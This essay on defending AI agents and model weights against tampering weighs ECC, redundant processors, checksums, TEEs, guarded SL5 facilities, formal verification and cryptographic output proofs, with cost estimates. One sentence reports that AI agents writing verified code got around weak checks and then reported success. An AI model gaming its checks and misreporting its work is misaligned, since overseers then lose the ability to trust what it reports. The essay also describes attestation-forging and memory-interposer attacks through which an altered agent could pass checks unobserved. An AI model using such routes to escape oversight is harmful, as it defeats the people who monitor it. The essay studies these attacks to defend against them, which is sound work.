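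He also pointed out that a proof doesn't have to simulate the world in detail. For example, one can prove that the total energy of a weight on a frictionless spring never changes. This limits how far the weight can move, and no one has to calculate its path. It is a good answer to the complaint that the world is too complicated to simulate, but the limit holds only if no one pushes the weight.

Another participant in the discussion objected that the rules for bridges work because engineers want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules left out. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices probably won't withstand powerful adversaries. He therefore wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries, so someone still has to specify the class.

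Much of Dickson's criticism concerns harm outside the machine. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes of a single very simple cell. This objection is much weaker here, because proving that a chip resists alteration requires a model of only the chip and its immediate surroundings. His question about whether the machine matches the proof still fully applies. He also thinks that guaranteeing a synthesiser won't make a dangerous pathogen is far more useful than putting the chance at 1%. He and Omohundro may therefore still disagree about how low engineers can get such probabilities in the near future.

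### What a proof can promise

These arguments rule out absolute exclusion, but not proofs relative to a fault model. Such a proof shows that in every world of some class C, the environment can't change a particular part X of the agent. The overall risk is then

P(X changes) ≤ P(the world is outside C) + P(X changes and the world is in C).

The proof makes the last probability zero. For example, suppose engineers estimate a 0.1% chance that the hardware will depart from its fault model within a year, and a 5% chance that a software bug will let another program edit the agent's log while the hardware works properly. A proof that no such bug exists lowers the upper bound on the total risk from 5.1% to 0.1%.

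More proofs about the same class C can't lower the remaining 0.1%. Engineers would have to improve the hardware, protect its surroundings, or redesign the system so that they can prove the result for a wider class, such as one that allows three bit flips per block of memory instead of two. To reach zero by proof alone, they would have to prove the result for every possible world, which is impossible because in one of those worlds the environment overwrites the agent at the first step.

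## What do engineering defences achieve, and what do they cost?

No proof can remove the chance that hardware will depart from its fault model, but engineers can lower it in many ways. Most of these defences store or calculate something more than once and compare the results. Error-correcting memory slows a graphics card by a few per cent, while a facility meant to keep out a hostile government might cost tens of billions of dollars. Some of the cheaper defences work well against accidents but fail against an attacker who understands them.

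### Error-correcting memory

Server memory typically stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5% more storage. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the hardware reads the block, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. Seven of the check bits allow 2⁷, or 128, patterns of mismatches, enough to assign a different pattern to each of the 71 data and check bits and one to "no error". The pattern therefore shows which bit to flip back. The eighth check bit covers the whole block and lets the hardware distinguish one flip from two.

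Bigger blocks need proportionally fewer check bits. NVIDIA's workstation cards seem to store 2 bytes of check data for every 32 bytes, or 6.25%, according to Lin and colleagues in *GPUThor*. The cards keep the check data in a separate region of ordinary memory, so reading it also takes time. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues found that switching on ECC in an A6000 reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and made machine-learning programs run 3–10% slower.

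Lin and colleagues report in *GPUBreach* that two cloud providers avoided this overhead by renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. This seems a poor tradeoff for anyone running a model on them, since flipping one critical exponent bit can ruin the model.

ECC does not protect against arithmetic errors, and three bit flips in one block can get past it. ECC does detect two flips, but they can still be dangerous. Lin and colleagues found that the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after an uncorrectable error is detected. It can do billions of operations in that time, so the attacker's program could use the corrupted data before the GPU stops.

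Stopping the card also takes it out of service. Recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes, so an attack that causes one uncorrectable error per hour of running could make the card unavailable for a quarter of the time. After each such error, the card permanently retires the affected row of memory. After nine of these errors in one bank (a section of the memory), the card can report itself as defective, so a persistent attacker could force the owner to replace it.

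### Running the calculation more than once

The direct way to catch wrong arithmetic is to repeat it on another processor. Some car controllers have two cores that run the same program in step, while a circuit compares their outputs. A mismatch shows that one core is wrong but not which, so the controller has to stop or try again. With three copies, it can take a majority vote and continue. If faults are rare and independent, the vote fails far less often than a single copy.

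Two copies need about twice the chips and electricity of one, and three need about three times as much. Chips and electricity make up most of the cost of running a large AI model.

Comparing GPUs is also harder than comparing simple processors, because two working GPUs can give slightly different answers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right it gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 101. Engineers therefore have to either ignore small differences or force both GPUs to add in the same order, which can slow them down.

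An operator can save computation by repeating only a random sample of the work. Rechecking 1% of a chip's outputs on another machine adds about 1% more computation, and an average of 99 wrong outputs get through before the operator catches one. That average doesn't depend on how often the chip fails. The operator would catch the worst of ByteDance's chips, which were wrong every time, after about 100 outputs. Catching a chip that is wrong once in a hundred million times would take about ten billion outputs, but that chip would also do harm much more slowly. Sampling is therefore useful only where 99 ordinary errors are tolerable and the first error couldn't be a disaster.

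### Checksums in matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a large model is matrix multiplication, and engineers can check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. The method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, calculates what the product's row and column sums should be directly from the two original matrices, then compares them with the actual sums.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The check goes as follows:

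1. Add up the columns of A to get (4, 6), and multiply this by B. The result is (4×5 + 6×7, 4×6 + 6×8) = (62, 72), which should match the column sums of AB.
2. Add up the rows of B to get 11 and 15, and multiply A by these. The results are 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93, which should match the row sums of AB.

Now suppose a bit flips and the processor returns 58 instead of 50.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Sum | Expected sum |
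|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | **58** | 101 | 93 |
| Sum | 62 | 80 | | |
| Expected sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The second row and the second column are both 8 too high, so the wrong entry must be where they cross. Subtracting 8 corrects it.

Some combinations of errors cancel out. If the processor returned (27, 14) and (35, 58), every entry would be wrong by 8, yet all four sums would be correct. More elaborate codes can correct more errors, but *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025) proves an upper limit on what its code can correct. None of these codes helps if a number changes before the check begins. If the 8 in B had already become 24, the product and the expected sums would agree, because both would use the wrong number.

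The checks can add very little arithmetic. If A has m rows and B has n columns, the column check adds about 1/m to the number of multiplications, and the row check adds about 1/n. When m and n are both 4,096, the two checks together add about 0.05%. But when a language model writes one word at a time for one user, A may have only one row, in which case the column check repeats the whole multiplication. The row check still adds only about 1/n, and if B holds the model's weights, engineers can sum each of its rows in advance.

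Checksums add more overhead through memory access and programming work than through arithmetic. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) points out that they need extra memory accesses, and memory access already limits the speed of most language models. Engineers also have to add the checks to many different GPU programs. The paper proposes protecting only selected layers, partly because later layers of a model often correct errors themselves. It estimates the saving by counting arithmetic operations, which is a weak measure if memory access is the main bottleneck.

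Rounding also makes faults harder to detect. In bfloat16, numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, so rounding can change each by up to 1/256. Across a row of 4,096 such numbers, the rounding errors could total as much as 16. An alarm that goes off only above 16 would never give a false alarm, but it would miss most faults in the fraction bits. If the rounding errors are independent, their total is usually about 0.14. An alarm set at 0.87, about six times that, would give only a few false alarms per billion checks, but it would still miss a bit flip that turned 1.25 into 1.75.

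*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) takes the same approach, setting the limit for bfloat16 products based on measured false alarms. It cites earlier work on language-model training that found that low precision constrains checksums. Checksums will catch an error that sends a number to 10^38 but miss many of the small errors in the fraction bits that defective processors tend to produce.

### Screening chips and hashing weights

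Operators can also look for faulty chips directly by running programs whose correct answers they know. Taking each chip out of service for an hour of testing a month takes up about 0.14% of its time. But a chip that goes bad between monthly tests will stay in service for about two weeks on average before the next test, which may well miss the fault, as ByteDance found.

A deployed model's weights should never change, so an operator can check them with a hash, a short fingerprint used in memory checking. Seven billion 16-bit weights take up 14 GB. A GPU that reads 700 GB a second can read them all in 20 milliseconds, so a check every minute would take about 0.03% of the GPU's time, plus the time to calculate the hash.

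This check adds little overhead, but it covers only the weights, so it would have missed the *GPUBreach* attack on a mathematical library. If it runs once a minute, it can also miss an attacker who changes the weights for ten seconds and then restores them.

During training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. But in many training runs several machines hold copies of the same weights, and engineers can compare those copies. This catches damage to one copy, but not a wrong calculation that one machine shares with the rest, because all the machines then apply the same wrong update.

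### Checkpoints and restarts

When a check finds an error, the operator needs an undamaged version to go back to. Large training runs therefore save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training, at regular intervals. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means losing more work at each failure. If saving takes time C, failures come M apart on average, and the run saves after every interval T, the share of time lost is roughly

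C/T + T/(2M).

The second term is there because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. The total is smallest when T = √(2CM).

If six cases of silent corruption made up 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run, there were about 430 interruptions in all, or one every three hours. With M at three hours and a save time of one minute, the best interval is about 19 minutes, and the run loses 10.5% of its time. Cutting the save time to six seconds lowers the loss to 3.3%. (The save times are invented for illustration, and restarting takes time too.)

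This calculation assumes that someone notices each failure at once. If a silent error damages the model and nobody notices for two weeks, all the checkpoints from those two weeks contain the damage. The operator has to keep older checkpoints, find the last good one and repeat the two weeks of work, about a quarter of a 54-day run.

Restoring a deployed agent can't undo an email the agent has already sent, and it may remove the agent's record of sending it. The restored memory would be consistent but too short, like the histories that Orseau and Ring's environment produces by cutting off recent entries. A separate log of the agent's actions that survives the restoration would help.

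### Hardened chips and shielding

Engineers can make a chip less sensitive to particles by building the transistors on an insulating layer, so that a strike releases less charge where it can affect the circuit. They can also design storage cells that hold each bit at several connected points, so that when a particle disturbs one point, the others restore it.

These designs take up more space on the chip, and manufacturers sell too few of them to match the speed of ordinary processors. The main processor in NASA's Perseverance rover runs at up to 200 MHz, compared with over 3,000 MHz for a typical laptop. A slow, hardened processor could run the clean-up robot's emergency stop but not a large language model.

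Shielding doesn't slow the processor, but it is heavy. Halving the number of cosmic-ray neutrons at ground level takes roughly half a metre of concrete, and a tenfold reduction takes nearly two metres, which is possible for a building but not for a small robot. For most data centres, ECC is a more cost-effective defence against flips in memory because it repairs single flips from any cause, whereas shielding doesn't prevent those caused by worn circuits or Rowhammer.

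### Why attackers need different defences

Voting, sampling and checksums work against accidents because an accident is unlikely to affect the original and the check in the same way, but an attacker can do so deliberately.

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of finding a method that works on a particular chip design. If all three copies of a calculation run on that design, the method works on all of them, so the majority vote fails 20% of the time. Using three designs with unrelated weaknesses lowers this to about 10%, a small gain for having to maintain three systems. If the attacker keeps trying until the chance for each design is above one half, the vote is more likely to fail with three designs than with one.

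A secret can restore some of the protection. In the matrix example, four errors of 8 left every sum unchanged. If the checker multiplies the second column by 3 before adding up each row, the first row should give 19 + 3×22 = 85, but the altered row gives 27 + 3×14 = 69. An attacker who knew the multiplier could choose errors that cancelled again, so the checker has to pick multipliers at random and keep them secret. Cryptography applies the same idea to stored data, and the best defences against an attacker who controls the computer depend on secret keys inside the processor.

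### Encrypted memory and attestation

Many server processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an encrypted area of memory meant to keep out even the computer's owner. Intel's SGX was an early version. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

A TEE can also provide attestation, a report of which code and data it has loaded, signed with a key held in the hardware. A company could refuse to send its model's weights to a rented computer until it had checked this report. NVIDIA describes the check as typically a one-time event at start-up that doesn't slow later requests. A check made only at start-up can't show what happens to the program afterwards.

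Encryption alone doesn't prevent alteration. If an attacker flips one bit of encrypted memory, the processor may still decrypt the data and use it, though the attacker can't choose the result. In current server TEEs, the flip scrambles a 16-byte block, which holds eight bfloat16 weights. About half of the scrambled weights would have a magnitude of at least 2, and most of those would be enormous. The attacker can therefore wreck the model but can't control how its behaviour changes. Copying an old encrypted block back to the same address is more precise, because the block decrypts correctly to its old contents.

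To prevent both attacks, the processor needs keyed tags and a counter, as an agent's log does. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) lists tampering and replay (sending old data again) among the threats to messages about protected memory in computers with several processors, and recommends encryption with integrity checks. But *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that server TEEs dropped the integrity and replay protection for main memory that the earlier desktop version had. The change was meant to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Even a model with seven billion weights needs 14 GB, so the older protection was unusable for large models.

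In 2025 researchers showed that someone with access to a server could exploit this cheaply, using an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. A team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built one for less than 50 euros. In their attack, called Battering RAM, the board behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The researchers say this allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Intel acknowledges that the attack gave them arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX. For an agent in such a TEE, this is a direct unobserved channel. The board works only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

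The TEE.fail attack works on the newer DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. Their board only observes the encrypted data, which is enough because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. They recorded how known values looked when encrypted, recognised them while the processor was signing, and worked out the secret key from the order in which they appeared.

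Intel's hardware uses that key to authenticate attestation reports. With it, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report that any program was running in a genuine TEE. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads without protection while passing the checks. A dishonest owner could likewise run an altered agent and give customers a valid attestation that it was unaltered. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, but Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed at three minutes.

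Intel has told the researchers that it can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) agrees that a fix needs new hardware and notes that the desktop version of SGX resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write. Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks of this kind as outside what their TEEs are meant to stop.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a later attack that extracted a root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack used only software, so restricting physical access to the servers wouldn't have prevented it.

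Adding machines can also weaken a system that relies on attestation keys. If a customer accepts a report from any genuine processor, an attacker needs to extract only one processor's key. If 1,000 machines each have an independent 0.1% chance of having their key extracted, the chance that at least one key is extracted is about 63%. Some users of TEEs have responded by accepting reports only from particular processors in known locations, so they again depend on whoever guards the building.

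### Guarded facilities

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for AI developers. The levels are based on an analysis of 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop attackers as capable as nation states, and SL5 covers the case where the developer is one of a state's top targets.

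RAND's main concern was theft, but a thief and a saboteur often need the same access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists integrity as a goal alongside secrecy. The draft standard assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its defences include a network with no outside connections, shielded rooms and equipment racks, and a rule that only signed code may run on the chips that hold the most sensitive models. It also requires two people to approve critical operations.

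Some of these measures work much better against theft than against alteration. For example, the standard limits how fast data can leave the most secure area, so that copying the weights would take too long. But making a small change to the weights requires little data to be sent in either direction. The *PrisonBreak* attack needed at most 25 bit flips, while a copy of a seven-billion-weight model is over 100 billion bits. Thiergart and colleagues accept that an operator worried about sabotage may need to meet more of the building requirements than one worried only about theft of weights and keys.

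The most specific public cost estimate is in Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which says full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States would need "tens of billions in funding". It gives no breakdown, so it's unclear how much of this would pay for security and how much for the chips and buildings that any large data centre needs. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and sometimes impossible to add later. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says companies probably wouldn't pay for this level of protection without government help.

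Restrictions on how people can use the models may be a bigger obstacle than money. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) claims that developers could already use proven technology to build SL5 centres for running trained models. These centres would use data diodes (links that physically carry data in only one direction) and formally verified protocols between their parts. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other work. An agent that needs to browse the web or install new programs couldn't work there.

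RAND's design does not contradict Nevo's view that no existing facility can both fully use a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. The design protects a trained model by giving up many of its uses, and it does not cover training.

Developers seem to be well short of SL5. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4. She described this as her own estimate, and it is now more than a year old. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, also states that current best practice doesn't reach SL5.

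A guarded building makes an interposer much harder to install, so it addresses the main weakness of TEEs. It doesn't stop an insider who has permission to change the model, a chip that was altered in the factory, or neutrons, which can pass through the roof. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a TEE in the computer's main processor, so it also has that TEE's weaknesses.

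### Comparing the defences

The prices below mix measurements with the worked examples above, which the table marks as examples.

| Defence | Main target | Price | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One flipped bit per block | 12.5% more storage in servers; 3–10% slower machine learning on an A6000 | Three flips in a block; wrong arithmetic |
| Two or three processors | A fault in one processor | About two or three times the chips and power | Anything that affects all the copies |
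| Rechecking 1% of outputs | Chips that keep making errors | About 1% more computing (example) | About 99 errors get through first (example) |
| Checksums | Wrong matrix products | 0.05% more multiplications for large matrices (example), plus memory traffic | Small errors; inputs that were already wrong |
| Screening | Defective chips | 0.14% of chip time (example) | Missed over 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs |
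| Hashing weights | Changed weights | At least 0.03% of GPU time (example) | Changed code; changes between checks |
| Checkpoints | Failures that someone notices | 3–10% of training time (example) | Silent errors saved in the checkpoints |
| Hardened chips | Particle strikes | Much slower processors | Attackers who can change the software |
| TEE with attestation | The operating system and other programs | Extra work that weighs most on small jobs, according to NVIDIA | Battering RAM, TEE.fail and the 2026 attack on AMD |
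| SL5 facility | Spies and saboteurs | Tens of billions of dollars, by Nevo's estimate; few outside connections | Trusted insiders; particle strikes |

Some defences against accidents add little computing time, even in combination. An operator who accepted a 10% slowdown from ECC, rechecked 1% of outputs and spent 3% on checkpoints would need about 14% more computing time for the same work, compared with 100% more for running everything twice.

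Whether to run a second copy depends on how much one error could cost. Meta's Llama 3 run had about one known case of silent corruption per 400 years of GPU time. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, duplicating 400 years of work costs about $7 million. If the run also had errors that nobody noticed, the cost per error caught would be lower, perhaps by a lot. But even at $700,000 per error, full duplication makes sense mainly for an agent that could do hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of damage with a single wrong calculation.

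## What does verification cost, and when is it the better buy?

An operator pays for a second processor for as long as it runs, but most of the cost of a proof comes before the system is switched on. For decades, that upfront cost limited verification to small, critical programs. By late 2026, AI systems that write proofs had reduced it sharply, though people still had to decide what to prove and check that the theorem meant what they wanted.

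### The price of seL4

The effort that went into the seL4 kernel is unusually well documented. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. Proving that its C code meets its specification took about 20 more, roughly nine of which went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total at about 25 person-years and thinks doing it again would take fewer than ten.

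The integrity proof took comparatively little work, just over seven months for one person, because the team could prove integrity about the short specification and the main proof then carried the result down to the code. The secrecy proof took about 41 person-months, partly because the team had to change the specification and the scheduler. A buyer who cares only about alteration needs only the integrity proof.

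*verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the total cost at less than $400 per line of code. It says this excludes one-off spending on tools, but the project's detailed accounts come to $362 a line with the tools included. The same accounts include an estimate of $127 a line for a similar kernel built with the existing tools.

seL4 cost two to three times as much per line as Pistachio, an unverified kernel from a similar university setting, and roughly ten to twenty times as much as ordinary firmware, which costs $20–40 a line. Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for a high level of conventional security certification, which would come to $8.7 million for seL4 and give less assurance than verification.

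Other verified software has taken less total work. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, had taken about three person-years by 2009. Fiat Cryptography, built by Chlipala and his colleagues, generates arithmetic code for cryptography together with a proof that the code is correct. Chrome uses its output for most secure web connections. Once such a generator exists, each further routine needs little extra proof work.

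Researchers often compare projects by lines of proof per line of code. *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) reproduces a list of these ratios, from 20 for seL4 to 5 for a system called Ironclad, and calls the comparison misleading. A low ratio may reflect a better tool, a simpler program or a weaker theorem.

### When the code changes

A proof covers one version of a program, so every change can reopen it. The seL4 team recorded what several changes cost:

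| Change to seL4 | Work on the code | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | 1 day | About a week at most |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use rights to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last change was small but took a lot of proof work. It made the kernel create and delete rights while delivering messages, which many parts of the proof had assumed would never happen. The work of maintaining a proof therefore depends more on how many earlier conclusions relied on the changed lines than on how many lines changed.

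Organising the proofs better can lower this cost. Gerwin Klein reported at the seL4 Summit (2025) that the share of Arm platforms with a verified seL4 had risen from 13% to 90% in a year, and that one new platform had needed no work from proof engineers.

An agent's own software is a poor candidate for verification because it may change every week. The small program that controls who may write to the agent's log is a much better candidate, since it does a narrow job and should rarely need to change.

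### Proofs written by AI

The strongest evidence of lower costs is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). The two researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days, including the time to build their method from scratch. The proof has about 1.6 million lines. If both worked full time, the project took about 0.6 person-years. At roughly $140,000 a year, the wage implied by seL4's accounts, the labour cost about $12 per line of kernel code. That excludes fees for AI and computers, and the cost of writing xv6, which already existed.

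Their theorem also covers things that seL4's proofs assume or leave out, including start-up code, several processor cores running at once, and a disk that writes directly to memory. It implies that an unverified program running in xv6's sandbox can change only files that it inherits permission to use. This protects an agent's log, provided the program doesn't inherit permission to use it.

The proof doesn't rule out one process learning another's secrets, or guarantee that the system will keep producing output. It also relies on a model of the hardware, and the researchers found a bug in the official RISC-V description they started from. The agents needed expert direction, and the researchers' prompts came to about three times the length of their paper.

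Web pages contain JavaScript that the browser translates into machine code as it runs, and attackers often exploit mistakes in that translation. A proof about this part of the browser therefore matters to any agent that visits websites. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that Ebner and a group of AI agents built and verified in four weeks, with about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof. The theorem covers the finished program, including all the machine code it can generate, so nobody has to trust the C compiler.

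But the theorem guarantees only that the engine won't crash, where a crash includes accessing forbidden memory. It doesn't rule out writing the wrong data to memory the engine is allowed to change. If an agent kept its notes in that memory, such a write could replace one note with another. Ebner points out that the proof establishes stronger facts internally, although the final theorem doesn't state them. He had not yet released the code or the proof, so outsiders couldn't check either.

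Small programs cost much less to verify. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average of 28 minutes and less than a dollar in AI fees per program. It contrasts this with the five months of manual work spent verifying a parser for X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, though the parser was probably a much harder job.

The cost of published successes can also understate the price of verification, because failed attempts cost money too. In *Vero* (2026), a test of agents on 43 software repositories, the median fully verified repository cost $43 with GPT-5.5 and $42 with Claude Opus 4.8. The median unfinished attempt cost $53 with either model. If half the attempts fail, each success costs nearly $100 once the failures are included. These figures are approximate, since the benchmark had direct cost measurements for only about a third of its results.

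### What people still have to check

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but not, by itself, easier to trust. The proof steps were already easy to trust, because a small checker can reject an invalid step anywhere in 1.6 million lines without anyone reading them. People still have to read the theorem, its definitions and the hardware description. They have reason to read these carefully, because agents that wrote cryptographic software in the language Ada/SPARK tried to get around weak checks and then reported success.

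The savings in expert time can still be large. The same Ada/SPARK project needed roughly 20–40 times less supervision than comparable verification by hand. But if reviewing the theorem takes a week, it still takes a week when the proof takes an hour instead of a year. For small programs, review may become most of the work.

### What became of ARIA's programme

Britain's largest publicly funded programme for this kind of work changed direction for the same reason that proofs became cheaper. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out a research area for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, that would combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million for the resulting programme. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries behind a "gatekeeper"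 that would allow only actions with a mathematical safety guarantee.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled its £18 million plan to train specialised AI for this and moved the money to open-source tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA also dropped its planned next round of demonstrations in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity, with a funding call that ran until July 2026.

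In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds a political reason, which is that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. By then she had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he stayed on as an adviser. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. In August 2026 ARIA moved the whole research area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, without affecting active funding.

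So the programme continued, but it gave up its most ambitious goal. The new goal may be more useful for protecting an agent from outside alteration, because a verified firewall closes a route into the agent's computer, whereas a gatekeeper only checks what comes out.

### Proving that an output came from the stated weights

A proof about a kernel says nothing about the GPU that runs the model. Cryptography offers a way to check the model's output without trusting that GPU. It works in four steps:

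1. The developer publishes a commitment c to the weights W. This is a short value calculated from the weights, and nobody can feasibly find other weights that give the same value.
2. A provider runs the model f on an input x and gets the output y.
3. The provider calculates a proof that it knows weights W which match c and for which f(W, x) = y.
4. The customer checks the proof against c, x and y.

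If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the weights. Because the customer tests the result rather than the machine, the check catches an altered weight whether the cause was a neutron, a worn circuit or an attacker.

Matrix multiplication shows how checking can be easier than recalculating. Suppose the provider claims that M is the product of two n × n matrices A and B, using whole numbers modulo a large prime p. The customer picks a random list r of n numbers and tests whether

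A(Br) = Mr (modulo p).

This test takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, which is over 1,300 times fewer when n is 4,096. If M is wrong, some row of M − AB has a nonzero entry d. The test can pass only if that row times r is zero. For any choice of the other entries of r, exactly one of the p possible values for the entry that multiplies d makes the result zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in 2 × 10¹⁸ when p is near 2⁶¹.

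The provider has to commit to M before it learns r, or it could choose errors that cancel. To avoid exchanging messages with the customer, the provider usually calculates r from a hash of M and the rest of the claim. A full proof links many such tests and adds others for the steps between matrix products. Developers first have to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so the proof applies to the converted model.

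Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proofs for models with 13 billion weights that each take under 15 minutes to produce and occupy less than 200 kilobytes. An ordinary pass through such a model takes a GPU about a second or less, so proving it takes roughly a thousand times as long. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for a model with a trillion weights would take about 19 hours. Provers have probably improved since 2024, but they would need to be far faster to prove every output of a busy agent.

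Even a perfect proof leaves several routes open:

- If someone altered the weights before the developer committed to them, the proof will faithfully confirm that the output came from the altered weights. The same goes for silent errors during training.
- If someone edited the agent's notes, the false notes are part of the input x, and the proof takes x as given.
- If a faulty controller changes the action after the model has chosen it, the output was still correct.

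Ammann points out that people who receive a proof also need good reason to believe it concerns the system they are actually using.

### Recomputing a sample

Repeating a calculation on a trusted machine takes much less computing time than proving it was done correctly. The repeat can even take less time than the original. A language model writes an answer one piece at a time, but a checker already has the whole answer and can process all the pieces together.

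Rounding differences between GPUs complicate the comparison. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a compact record of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker compares this record with its own and allows for small differences. In the paper's tests, the method detected changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision, without false alarms.

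Sampling works well against frequent changes and badly against rare ones. If a fraction q of the outputs are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

When 1% of outputs are wrong, 459 checks give a 99% chance of catching at least one. When only one in a million is wrong, the same chance takes about 4.6 million checks. Checks will soon catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, since it has to do so often to save money, but they can miss a saboteur, who may need only one wrong answer.

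The operator can do better by always checking the outputs that matter most. If 50 of an agent's 100,000 daily outputs authorise payments, rechecking all 50 before the money moves adds about 0.05% to the computing bill. But the checker needs its own copy of the weights, which also needs protection. Like the cryptographic proof, it can't detect false inputs or original weights that were already bad.

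### Comparing like with like

These methods exclude different things, so a lower price doesn't by itself make one of them a better buy.

| Method | What it excludes | Main assumption | First cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel proof by hand (seL4) | One program changing another against the policy | The hardware behaves as modelled | $127–362 per line, code included | New proof work after changes |
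| Kernel proof with AI (xv6) | Whatever the theorem states | The same, and people have understood the theorem | About $12 per line in labour, plus AI and computers | Little long-term evidence yet |
| Cryptographic proof of each output | Outputs that don't match the committed weights and the input | The cryptography is sound and the original weights were good | Converting the model | About 1,000 times the computing |
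| Recomputing a sample | Frequent wrong outputs | The second machine is sound | A second copy of the model | In proportion to the share checked |
| Error correction and duplicate processors | Faults within the fault model | Few faults at once, and no shared cause | Extra hardware | From a few per cent to 100% or more |

The cost of duplicate processors is proportional to the number of servers and barely depends on the size of the program. A software proof costs almost the same however many servers run the program, but doubling the program's size may more than double the cost of the proof. Ammann writes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and she hopes AI will change this.

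Regulation can also affect whether verification is worth its cost. At the seL4 Summit (2026), June Andronick said that the draft European security standard for operating systems had accepted formal verification as a way to establish integrity. Otherwise, the maker of a verified kernel would also have had to pay for weaker evidence, such as an automated scan of its code.

### One agent on one server

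Suppose an agent runs on a rented server with one NVIDIA A6000 card, at an assumed $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year. It shares the server with programs from the internet, some hostile. Only one program, 1,000 lines long, may write to the agent's log. The server has a 64-bit Arm processor and runs seL4, so the owner gets the kernel's integrity proof free and needs to verify only the log program. A proof has to last five years to justify its cost.

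| Risk | What the owner can buy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A flipped bit in the card's memory | Error correction, at the 3–10% slowdown that Lin and colleagues measured | $530–1,750 |
| Wrong arithmetic | A second card that repeats everything | $17,520 |
| A bug in the log program | A proof by hand, at seL4's prices | $25,000–72,000 |
| The same bug | A proof with AI, at xv6's labour cost | About $2,400, plus AI fees |
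| A Rowhammer attack from a program on the same card | A separate card for the other programs | Up to $17,520 |
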